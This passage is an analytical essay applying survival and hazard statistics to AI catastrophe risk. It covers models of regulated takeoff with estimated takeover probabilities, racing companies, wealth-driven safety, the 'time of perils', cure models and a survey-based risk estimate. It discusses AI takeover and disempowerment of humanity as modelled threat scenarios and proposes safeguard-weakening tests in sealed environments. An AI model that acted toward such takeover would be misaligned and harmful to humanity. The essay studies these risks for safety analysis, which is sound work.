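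Elbers and Ridder (1982) showed that observed differences between people can separate a truly falling hazard from a mixture of constant ones. Suppose a training course doubles everyone's chance of finding a job, and whether people take it is unrelated to their frailty (here, how employable they are). At first, 10 percent of untrained people and 20 percent of trained people find work each month. If each person's chance is constant and frailty has a gamma distribution with a variance of 1, the rates after ten months are 5 percent for the untrained and 6.7 percent for the trained. The gap narrows because the trained group loses its most employable members sooner. If instead everyone were equally employable and each person's chance halved over the ten months, the rates would be 5 and 10 percent, and the trained group would still find work twice as fast.

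This requires the average frailty to be finite. The positive stable distribution used earlier has an infinite average, and the gap never narrows under it. If a is 0.6, trained people find work 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast at every point. The data would look the same if the hazard truly fell and the course were less effective. Heckman and Singer (1984) replaced the finite average with a condition on how quickly very high frailties become rare. Either way, a conclusion about the hazard depends on an assumption about frailties, which nobody can observe.

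Honoré (1993) showed that neither condition is necessary if the same people are unemployed more than once. Someone who twice took a long time to find work is probably hard to employ, and comparing a person's own spells holds that frailty fixed. Proschan's data were of this kind, since each aircraft contributed many intervals between failures.

Two runs of an agent on the same task are less informative than one person's two spells of unemployment. The spells can differ in length, but both runs have the same length, and we learn only whether each reached the end. The prefix assumption is therefore necessary for agents.

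### A world that runs only once

None of these methods works directly for a terminal catastrophe. We have only one world, which cannot have a second spell after the event, and no comparison group of worlds that differ from ours in a known way. We cannot even estimate the pooled curve, because no catastrophe has happened.

In the two-world example, the aggregate hazard falls even though the hazard in each world is constant. Now suppose instead that there is only one possible world, and its hazard falls along the same path because safeguards keep improving. Both models give the same probability of surviving to every date, so a record of survival, however long, leaves the odds between them unchanged.

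Information about causes could separate a truly falling hazard from a mixture of constant ones. Zhao changed the lists while keeping the steps the same, and found that longer lists made the arithmetic harder. Developers could similarly weaken one safeguard in a sealed test environment and see whether dangerous behaviour becomes more common. It should if the hazard has fallen because that safeguard works, but weakening the safeguard should make little difference if the systems were never dangerous. This test can only detect dangers that appear in the test environment.

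Lesser failures that recur also provide evidence. Suppose developers recorded 20 serious incidents in one period and 8 in the next, and people used AI equally often and in similar ways in both. If the rate were constant, the chance that 8 or fewer of the 28 incidents would occur in the second period would be about 1.8 percent. This would be evidence that the incident rate had really fallen, just as Proschan could look for a trend in the intervals between failures of a single aircraft. If the counts were 14 and 14, they would give no sign that the systems had become safer, even if our estimate of the hazard of catastrophe had fallen because we were still alive.

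To apply either result to catastrophe, we would have to assume that the lesser failures have the same causes. We would also need something like the prefix assumption, that a system behaves in short tests as it would at the start of a long deployment. Zhao's models did worse on identical steps when the task was longer, so we can't take that assumption for granted.

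## How have hazard models of AI catastrophe been built, and what drives their results?

Modellers have no AI catastrophes to count, so they have to build the hazard from assumptions about what creates and removes danger. The hazard in such a model can fall because people make the world safer, because the modeller assumes that the danger ends at some point, or because the model averages over possible worlds and the most dangerous ones tend to suffer a catastrophe and drop out first. The resulting curves can look alike, but people's actions cause the decline only in the first case.

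### A cap on risk per month

Several of these models take their numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. It lists four ways to slow AI development in the United States. The most ambitious is a limit on the existential risk that each leading company may incur, for example 1 percent a month. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate a company's risk for the coming period, and the government would enforce the limit.

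The AI Futures Project illustrates this with a takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The limit on risk cuts that chance to about 40 percent. The project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

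With three companies, the project puts the average risk at roughly 1 percent per company per month. A 40 percent total risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent per company per month over 18 months. If the regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the average would have to fall to 0.57 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. If each company stayed at exactly 1 percent for 30 months, the total risk would be 59 percent, so a monthly limit controls the total only if the number of months is also limited.

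The project itself calls a limit of 1 percent a month enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The AI limit allows about 14,000 times more risk per hour, and the outcome would be much worse.

The limit would also apply to an estimate of the risk. Assessors who don't know how hard alignment is can only average the risk over the possibilities, and that average can fall as months pass without a catastrophe. A company could therefore come to meet the limit without becoming any safer.

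### Gan's equation and where its numbers come from

Gan turns the project's example into a model. If K is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard is

h(t) = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × exp(−K).

The state hazard comes from having a system of the current capability, and the step hazard comes from each advance in capability. Both grow as capability rises. Safety research adds to safety knowledge, K, and each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in K halves the hazard at a given capability and pace of advance. The main version of the model assumes this knowledge never goes out of date, so research on today's AI systems reduces the hazard from every later system by the same proportion.

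In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. The model's numbers come from very different sources.

| Number | Origin |
|---|---|
| 18-month takeoff, risks of 75 and 40 percent, a year before a rival catches up | The AI Futures Project's judgments |
| Computing power doubles every six months; half the full-speed hazard is state hazard; three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability range | Gan's assumptions |
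| Safety research adds 0.086 a month to K at full speed | Gan's fit to the 40 percent judgment |
| Hazard of 1.20 a month at the end of a full-speed takeoff | Derived from the 75 percent judgment and the assumed shape |
| 8 percent risk under one policy | Derived from everything above |

The third row matters most because it determines how effective safety research is in the model. Gan interprets the 40 percent figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing as usual and computing power held constant. The pause multiplies all later hazard by exp(−12σ), where σ is the knowledge gained each month. The cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.386, and waiting adds 0.018. To bring the total to 0.51, exp(−12σ) must be about 0.356, so σ is 0.086. Each month of ordinary safety research then removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

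As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. The estimate is a guess about what research could achieve, derived from a guess about what regulation could achieve. If the AI Futures Project had written 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would give a σ of about 0.037, less than half the current value.

Gan's conclusions about how productive safety research must be depend on the proportion by which a pause cuts the hazard, so they stay the same if the starting figure is lower than 75 percent. A lower figure scales down the hazard and the matching limit together. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

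### How one policy gets from 75 percent to 8

Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that the total hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month (about 1.6 percent for each of three companies) and that no stage of development arrives more than a year late.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. K must therefore reach at least ln 57, or 4.05. Even if a company put all its computing power into safety, K would grow by only 0.236 a month because of diminishing returns, so reaching 4.05 would take 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value implies, 30 months would be too short for any policy to keep both promises. With the σ of 0.037 from the 60 percent guess, and the limit and full-speed hazards unchanged,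 the minimum time would be about 31.5 months.

One policy that can work is to delay development by a year, though customers then get nothing for 30 months. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for that year, then follows the full-speed path of development. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development research that would have taken half of the total takes only an eighth, and the company can use the rest for safety.

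Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. Gan calls this the policy's productivity bound, because the regulator must be able to rule out anything lower. At the bound, K grows by 1.96 in the first year and by 2.78 during development, and the total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 2 percent at the fitted productivity. Comparing the 8 percent with the usual 75 percent risk at full speed understates the gain, because the 75 percent assumes the fitted productivity. If research is half as productive as the fitted value and the underlying dangers are the same, Gan puts the risk at full speed at 93.5 percent.

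If the hazard stayed at its limit of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent. The total is only 8 percent because the hazard is far below the limit for most of that time.

### Does the hazard in Gan's model fall?

By the last stage of the policy in Gan's model, safety knowledge has cut the hazard to less than a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. The hazard still rises throughout development because capability grows faster than protection, and it reaches the limit just as the final system arrives. Gan stops counting the hazard at that point because an AI of that ability, if it is still under control, could help to align its successors.

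The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the final system's state hazard, which is half of 0.0492 a month, continued afterwards and safety research kept adding to K at its ordinary rate, then at the productivity bound the cumulative hazard would rise by 0.41 and the total risk would rise from 8 to 39 percent. If K instead stopped growing, the hazard would stay at about 2.5 percent a month and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

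Gan also tests versions in which danger continues, rescaled so that the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. The ranking of policies changes in these versions. In the main version, a simple rule that slows development whenever the hazard would exceed the limit lowers the risk by 10.5 percentage points. When the state hazard continues after the takeoff, a similar rule lowers the risk by 52 points, because knowledge gained late then protects people for much longer.

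The results also depend on the assumption that old knowledge protects new systems. If half of that knowledge lost its value over the takeoff, the learn-first policy would fail at the fitted value for the productivity of safety research, because it would need about 1.07 times that value. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing development could increase the risk, because dangerous systems would be around for longer. In that case, a rule that cut capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would add 5.4 percentage points to the 75 percent risk.

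### Racing companies and rival countries

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same equation to three competing companies. Each gains from finishing earlier but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a risk of 4.1 percent.

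The speed of the race is an input, because Gan chose the value of being ahead so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. The slow path is a result of the model, and it is so safe mainly because K grows with calendar time. K rises by 0.086 a month, so another 51 months add 4.4 to it and divide the hazard at the last stage by about 80. Requiring every racing company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, would lower the risk only to 53.6 percent. Gan again assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

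*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a second country that follows six months behind the leader. With two countries, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff and lets the follower catch up when systems are most dangerous. The model assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either one reaches the final stage. This is a stronger assumption than in the single-company model, because one country's success must also make the other's systems safe.

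### Wealth that buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model existential risk from technology in general. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the hazard is

h = c × A^α × x^β.

Here c is a constant. People give up the remaining share, 1 − x, for safety, by paying for protection or banning dangerous products. Better technology raises the hazard (α > 0), but β is larger than α, so the hazard would fall if a society kept its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety.

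A planner chooses x to maximise welfare. While people are poor, more consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner lowers x, giving up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after economists' proposal that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

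Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If technology grows at a rate g and γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls at the rate

g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

The cumulative hazard is then finite, so civilization has a chance of surviving forever. At γ = 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the cumulative hazard to be finite. When γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

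In their simulation, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. It rises for another 25 years and then declines, eventually by only 0.4 percent a year, a rate at which it takes about 170 years to halve. The chance of lasting survival is about 65 percent, and more than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak.

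The hazard falls here because the world becomes safer, not because some worlds drop out of an average or because the modellers impose an end to the danger. With γ = 1 and the other values unchanged, the hazard approaches 1/t a year. Ord derived the same curve for an observer who is unsure how large a constant hazard is, but in that case no world becomes safer.

But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that society chooses the best policy and can always buy more safety without consuming less. They give an example of what can happen otherwise, in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)² and the divisor (1 + t)² represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and there is no chance of lasting survival, because technology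 grows faster but safety does not speed up with it.

With good policy, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because society skips ten risky years on its way to a safer future. In a December 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They are less sure about dangers that come from developing new technology itself. In the simplest case, without a policy response, the speed of development makes no difference to these dangers, though stopping altogether would avoid the later ones.

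Gan's scenario, by contrast, usually favours going slower. The results differ because safety has a different source in each model. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates month by month, even if capability stands still. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, safety comes from wealth, which grows with technology, so delaying technology also delays safety. Gan's account is more plausible for an 18-month takeoff, which leaves society little time to grow richer and more cautious, but wealth could matter more over centuries.

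### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) states this as the hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for several centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives.

Thorstad disputes the argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important because the risk is high. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, we can expect only about four more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe now saves relatively little. A high risk today makes prevention enormously valuable only if the risk will soon fall.

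Thorstad's model has a 20 percent risk in each of N perilous centuries and a much lower risk after that, so the chance of reaching safety is 0.8^N. The last two columns show the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of one century of human life.

| Perilous centuries | Chance of reaching safety | Value if later risk is 1% a century | Value if later risk is 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
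| 2 | 64% | 1.6 | 160 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.9 | 82 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.4 | 27 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The perilous period must be short, and the risk after it must be very low. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows that a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century to give humanity even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years.

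Thorstad doubts that such a steep fall is coming. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Those who hope humanity will grow wiser say little about how this would happen or how far it would lower the risk. Greater international unity, for example, could make nations care more about protecting all of humanity. But India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number each cares about by less than seven. For a country with 5 percent, the factor would be twenty. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a factor orders of magnitude larger.

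Settling other planets would protect humanity mainly from natural disasters. Thorstad cites Ord's estimates that existential risk over the next century is 1 in 6 overall and 1 in 10,000 from natural causes, so eliminating natural risk would hardly change the total.

Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he criticises Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft of it. He objects that consumption drives the risk in that draft, whereas the danger from AI or engineered diseases grows with technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Countries also tend to spend too little on protection that benefits everyone.

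Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right about the first objection, because technology itself now raises the hazard in their model, but the objection about spending still stands. They accept that poor policy could weaken or reverse their conclusions, and cite work arguing that actual policy is far from optimal.

Thorstad explicitly leaves out the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Gan makes a related assumption, that controlled AI will help align its successors, and therefore stops counting risk at the end of the takeoff. Thorstad's doubts don't refute this assumption, but neither model supports it.

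We can also treat the hypothesis as one possibility among others. If we give equal weight to a world where the risk stays at 20 percent a century forever and one where it falls to 0.1 percent after two centuries, surviving the first two centuries is no evidence of which world we are in, since both are equally dangerous until then. Our estimate for the third century is about 10 percent, half the original figure, because the risk has fallen in one of the two worlds. If we survive three more centuries, the estimate falls to about 7 percent, only because our survival has made the dangerous world less probable.

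### The same hazard today, five different futures

Every case in the next table starts with a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, the current hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. The first row is their model with no spending on safety, and the fourth is an approximate calculation from their simulation. In the third row, the hazard is constant over time in each possible world, but we are unsure how high it is, so we describe it with a gamma distribution with a shape of 1.

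| What happens to the hazard | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 2% a year with technology | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Stays constant | 10% | 63% |
| Constant in each world, but uncertain | 9% | 50% |
| Rises, then falls as people buy more safety | 13% | 35% |
| Drops to a hundredth after 200 years | 10% | 19% |

A hundred years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for one of these futures over another. The chance of surviving that long is 73 percent in the first row and 91 percent in the third, so survival would shift the odds between them by a factor of only 1.25. The shift would be smaller for the other pairs. Over a thousand years, the risk ranges from 19 percent to near certainty, and almost all of that range comes from the assumed structure of the hazard.

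## Does uncertainty about the hazard refute the claim that catastrophe is inevitable?

Uncertainty about the hazard defeats a common argument that catastrophe is inevitable, but doesn't refute the conclusion. The argument compounds an average yearly risk until the chance of survival is close to zero. This overstates the cumulative risk if the average is taken across possible worlds with different hazards. But even when the risk is calculated correctly, catastrophe is eventually certain if the hazard stays high enough forever in every possible world.

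### The error in compounding an average

In the two-world example, the hazard is either 10 or 0.1 percent a year, and the initial average is 5.05 percent. Compounding that average for fifty years gives a chance of survival of exp(−0.0505 × 50), or 8 percent. Averaging the two worlds' chances of survival instead gives half of exp(−5) plus half of exp(−0.05), or 48 percent.

| Years | Survival if we compound the average hazard | Survival if we average the two worlds |
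|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 60% | 68% |
| 50 | 8% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 18% |

The gap is an example of Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its values at several points is at least as high as its value at the average point. The curve exp(−H) bends this way because it drops steeply at first and then flattens out. So, where H is the cumulative hazard,

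average of exp(−H) ≥ exp(−(average of H)).

After fifty years, the average cumulative hazard is 2.525, which corresponds to 8 percent survival. In the hard world, the cumulative hazard is 5 and survival is 7 percentage points lower. In the easy world, the cumulative hazard is 0.05 and survival is 87 points higher. The two worlds are equally far from the average hazard, but survival rises much more in the easy world than it falls in the hard one.

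The inequality holds for any number of worlds and for hazards that change over time, so compounding the average hazard can overstate the risk but never understate it. The error grows roughly with the square of the time, so it is negligible in a forecast for next year but makes one for the next century unreliable.

### The same error with interest rates

Economists face this problem when they value benefits in the distant future. Weitzman (1998) argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that they should average discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today) instead of discount rates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent a year. At the average rate of 4 percent, a million dollars in a hundred years is worth about $18,000 today. Averaging the discount factors gives about $184,000, nearly all of it from the possibility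 that the rate is 1 percent.

The mathematics is the same as for survival, with the discount factor replacing the chance of surviving. Weitzman derives the earlier rule for the slope of the aggregate hazard.

Weitzman also considers a case in which we know the discount rate for the near future and are unsure only about later rates. The effective rate then stays constant until the uncertain period begins, and discounting over the near future still reduces the present value of everything after it. Similarly, if we knew that the hazard from AI would be 5 percent a year for the next twenty years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe during those years would be 37 percent, however unsure we were about later hazards.

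Weitzman's method was controversial in economics. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, discuss a puzzle in which two equally plausible ways of handling uncertain rates seem to give opposite results. They conclude that the long-run rate declines towards its lowest possible value if people plan their consumption optimally. Survival doesn't raise this puzzle, because the laws of probability allow only one way to combine the chances of surviving in different worlds.

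The effect requires uncertainty about something lasting. *Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) finds that effective discount rates fall well below the current rate when the uncertain rate is highly correlated over time. The next table shows fifty-year survival in our example if the difficulty of alignment can change, with an even chance of hard or easy each time.

| How long alignment stays hard or easy | Chance of surviving fifty years |
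|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% |
| 10 years | 14% |
| 25 years | 28% |
| Forever | 48% |

Compounding the average hazard would be nearly right if every new generation of AI posed an alignment problem unrelated to the last. Cappelen and colleagues' argument for long-run doom, in which new capabilities keep bringing new dangers, is strongest in this case. But if the difficulty of alignment depends mostly on lasting facts about how AI systems learn, compounding the average is badly wrong.

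### Twenty developers

People make the same mistake when they combine the risks from many developers. Suppose 20 companies build powerful AI, and each has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if alignment is hard and a 0.2 percent chance if it is easy. The average is 10.1 percent per company. If we treat the companies as independent at that average, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.899^20, or 12 percent.

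But if alignment is hard for one company, it is probably hard for the others. The chance that none causes a catastrophe is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent, in the hard world and 0.998^20, or 96 percent, in the easy one. The average is 49 percent. In both calculations we expect about two companies to fail if all 20 ran their course, but the failures now cluster, with four expected in the hard world and almost none in the easy one.

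The number of companies therefore matters less than in the independent calculation. Doubling it to 40 lowers the chance of survival from 49 to 46 percent, compared with a fall from 12 to 1.4 percent in the independent calculation. In the hard world, 20 companies are already almost certain to cause a catastrophe, so another 20 add little risk. Cutting the number to five would still raise the chance of survival to 66 percent.

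This treats the difficulty of alignment as the only thing the companies share. Part of the risk may instead come from individual companies' carelessness, which would be closer to independent from one company to another.

Correlation also increases risk when a single working safeguard is enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose a company has three such safeguards, and each fails with a probability of 20 percent in the hard world and 0.2 percent in the easy one. Treating them as independent and using their average failure rate gives a 0.1 percent chance that all three fail. The true figure is 0.4 percent, because the safeguards tend to fail together. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a similar effect in ecology, where runs of bad years make extinction more likely because a population has no time to recover between them.

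### What surviving forever would require

Averaging over worlds gives a much higher chance of surviving the next century, but if both hazards in the two-world example last forever, both worlds eventually end in catastrophe. The chance of survival is 18 percent after a thousand years, 0.3 percent after five thousand and about 1 in 44,000 after ten thousand.

Modeling uncertainty about the hazard with a gamma distribution slows the approach to certain catastrophe but doesn't prevent it. With a shape of 1 and a rate of 20, which gives an average hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance of survival is 2 percent after a thousand years and 0.2 percent after ten thousand. It keeps falling toward zero because the distribution includes hazards arbitrarily close to zero but no world in which the danger ends. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes the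 same curve in the work of Sozou, who used it to explain how an animal should value stored food if it doesn't know how likely rivals are to raid the store.

The chance of surviving forever is the average of exp(−H) over all worlds, where H is now a world's cumulative hazard over all time. A world with infinite cumulative hazard adds nothing to the average. If we give a 20 percent probability to a world whose cumulative hazard levels off at 0.5, that world adds 0.2 × exp(−0.5), or about 12 percentage points, even if the cumulative hazard is infinite in every other world. Ord points out that in such cases the chance of lasting forever grows the longer something survives.

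Medical statisticians use the same idea in cure models, which allow for patients who will never have a relapse. If a share c of patients is cured, and S_u(t) is the survival function of the rest, then

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S_u(t).

The curve levels off at c instead of falling to zero. According to *Continuously updated estimation of conditional hazard functions* (2025), economists call models with this property split population models, and reliability engineers call them limited-failure population models. Statisticians call such a distribution improper because its probabilities over all finite times add up to less than 1. However, *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) shows that we can treat "never" as one more possible outcome, with probability c.

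Cure models also show how hard it is to tell from data whether a danger has ended. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use data from a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. The full survival curve ends in a long plateau, which suggests that some patients are cured. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling, with no visible plateau.

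To estimate the cured share, researchers have to follow patients until nearly everyone who is not cured has relapsed. Before that, a patient who is still well could be cured or could relapse later, and researchers can't tell which from the data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of early and late results from six cancer trials, in which the early estimates of average survival could be far off in an unpredictable direction.

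One rule they describe requires the survival rate among the uncured to be less than 5 percent of the overall survival rate. If half of a group were cured and the rest had a hazard of 10 percent a year, the group would meet this rule after 37 years. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it would take about 3,700 years. For AI catastrophe, there is only one world to observe, so there is no survival curve to inspect. Fifty years without a catastrophe would raise the odds of no hazard, relative to a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, by only 5 percent.

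The case for a finite cumulative hazard must therefore come from a mechanism, such as the growing spending on safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2007) gives another. Imagine a margin of safety that moves up and down at random, with catastrophe if it ever reaches zero. If it starts at x, rises on average by m a year and has a yearly variance of v, the chance that it ever reaches zero is

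exp(−2xm/v).

With x = 2, m = 0.25 and v = 1, the chance of eventual catastrophe is 37 percent, and doubling the starting margin lowers it to 14 percent. If the margin has no upward trend (m = 0), catastrophe is eventually certain, however large the starting margin. Nobody knows whether safety from AI behaves like this, but the formula shows that humanity can have a lasting chance even if the danger never stops, as long as safety keeps improving on average.

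According to the same paper, failure is certain eventually if a model counts every cause, but not if it counts only one. If the hazard from AI were a constant 0.1 percent a year and all other dangers added 0.05 percent, some catastrophe would be certain eventually, but there would be a one-in-three chance that AI was not the cause. The certainty of an eventual catastrophe therefore does not show that AI will cause it.

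### How much comfort a falling hazard offers

A falling aggregate hazard does not make anyone safer, and most of the risk comes before the hazard is low. In the two-world example, the risk of catastrophe over fifty years is 52 percent. The first ten years account for 32 percentage points of this and the first twenty for 44, and the aggregate hazard stays above 1 percent a year throughout those twenty years.

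The 52 percent figure also already includes this fall, so anyone who lowers it because the hazard will decline counts the fall twice.

The average understates the risk if alignment is hard, in which case the chance of a catastrophe within fifty years is 99.3 percent. So a person who says that catastrophe is practically inevitable on that timescale has an even chance of being right, but would be mistaken to be sure of it.

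Uncertainty can also raise the risk. Jensen's inequality shows that uncertainty lowers the risk if the average hazard stays the same, but most people start from a best guess and then admit that it could be wrong, which can raise the average. Suppose someone's best guess is 1 percent a year, but 0.1 and 10 percent seem just as likely. The average hazard is then 3.7 percent. Compared with being certain of the best guess, this uncertainty raises the risk over ten years from 10 to 25 percent but lowers the risk over a century from 63 to 58 percent.

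### Bates's estimate of 1.6 percent

Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* is the best-known attempt to use uncertainty to lower the estimated risk from AI. It borrows a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used to explain why we see no alien civilizations. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each step from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The steps come from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

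| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97% | 95% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 73% | 76% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 63% | 69% |
| The AI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85% | 86% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57% | 76% |
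| This is an existential catastrophe | 87% | 91% |
| All six steps | 19% | 30% |

Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each one took a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer can make the product tiny, and high answers to the other steps can't offset it because no answer can exceed 100 percent. About half of the forecasts were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. The headline figure of 1.6 percent is the forecasts' geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability.

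The ordinary mean of the same forecasts is 9.65 percent. Several commenters on Bates's essay argued that this is the right summary if the forecasts describe worlds we might live in. By the essay's figures, there is a 7.6 percent chance that the risk is above 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent, so the overall risk can't be 1.6 percent.

One commenter tested the two averages with a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, when the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 or 49 percent. The ordinary mean is 25 percent, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent, and anyone who used that figure would expect to lose $11 and turn down a bet that makes money in the long run. For a decision that depends only on whether the catastrophe happens, we need the ordinary mean.

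The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's opinions about the same question. The commenter agreed that it is reasonable for pooling experts' forecasts, but said we should then spell out our remaining uncertainty and act on its ordinary mean. Bates replied that there may be no principled reason to prefer either average here, and that the distribution matters more than any single number.

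Someone who is certain that the risk is 50 percent and someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1 or 99 percent would both answer "50 percent" in a survey. The spread of survey answers measures how much people disagree, not how much the risk varies across possible worlds.

A few very low answers also greatly reduce the headline figure. It rose to about 7 percent when Bates reran the model without the lowest tenth of the answers, and Bates called this sensitivity an important limitation. Nearly all the respondents had themselves put the overall risk above 1.6 percent.

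The method also assumes that the steps are independent, and Bates describes it as "incredibly brittle" if they are not. As with the three safeguards, positive correlation makes it more likely that every step happens. If two steps each have a probability equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, the average chance that both happen is 25 percent when the two probabilities are unrelated and 41 percent when they are always equal.

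Another objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces a low number whatever the subject. One commenter repeatedly multiplied six random numbers between 10 and 90 percent. The average product is 0.5^6, which is also 1.6 percent. A model with six independent paths to catastrophe, each with a 50 percent chance, would give a 98 percent chance of catastrophe. Bates answered that critics should publish such a model, because Carlsmith's was the only one in the literature with a clear structure and probabilities.

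*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the essay among the third-prize winners and says that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

The model's most important limitation for the question of inevitability, which Bates points out, is its assumption that people build only one human-level AI. If containing the first doesn't guarantee that they can contain the next, the risk accumulates. If each system carried a 1.6 percent risk, fifty of them would bring the total to 55 percent. Even a correct estimate of 1.6 percent for one system would therefore not refute the argument for eventual doom.

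### Learning early which world we are in

Bates's broader point survives these objections, because the average risk is often not enough to decide what to do. Bates compares the problem to buying a house in a neighbourhood where a bad electrician called Smith wired some of the homes. The chance of a fire is 50 percent a year in a house that Smith wired and 1 percent in any other. If the average is 10 percent, there is an 18 percent chance that Smith wired this one. Expensive insurance might suit a house with a 10 percent risk, but none of the houses has that risk. The owner should replace the wiring if Smith did it and otherwise do very little, so finding out who wired the house is the most useful first step.

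The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose people would accept burdensome restrictions that cut the hazard from 10 to 1 percent a year if they knew alignment was hard. If alignment is easy, they carry on as before. The next table shows how the chance of surviving fifty years depends on when they find out which is true.

| When people find out that alignment is hard | Survival if it is hard | Overall survival |
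|---|---|---|
| Now | 61% | 78% |
| Year 5 | 39% | 67% |
| Year 10 | 25% | 60% |
| Year 20 | 10% | 53% |
| Never | 0.7% | 48% |

Waiting ten years loses more than half of the benefit. Most of the risk from the dangerous world comes early, which is why the aggregate hazard falls and why knowing about that world is most useful early on.

People can't rely on survival to learn which world they are in, because surviving makes the easy world look more likely even to people in the hard one. Those people would then see less reason for restrictions that they still need. People need evidence that could point to either world while there is still time to act, such as a test that an AI system can fail without doing serious harm.

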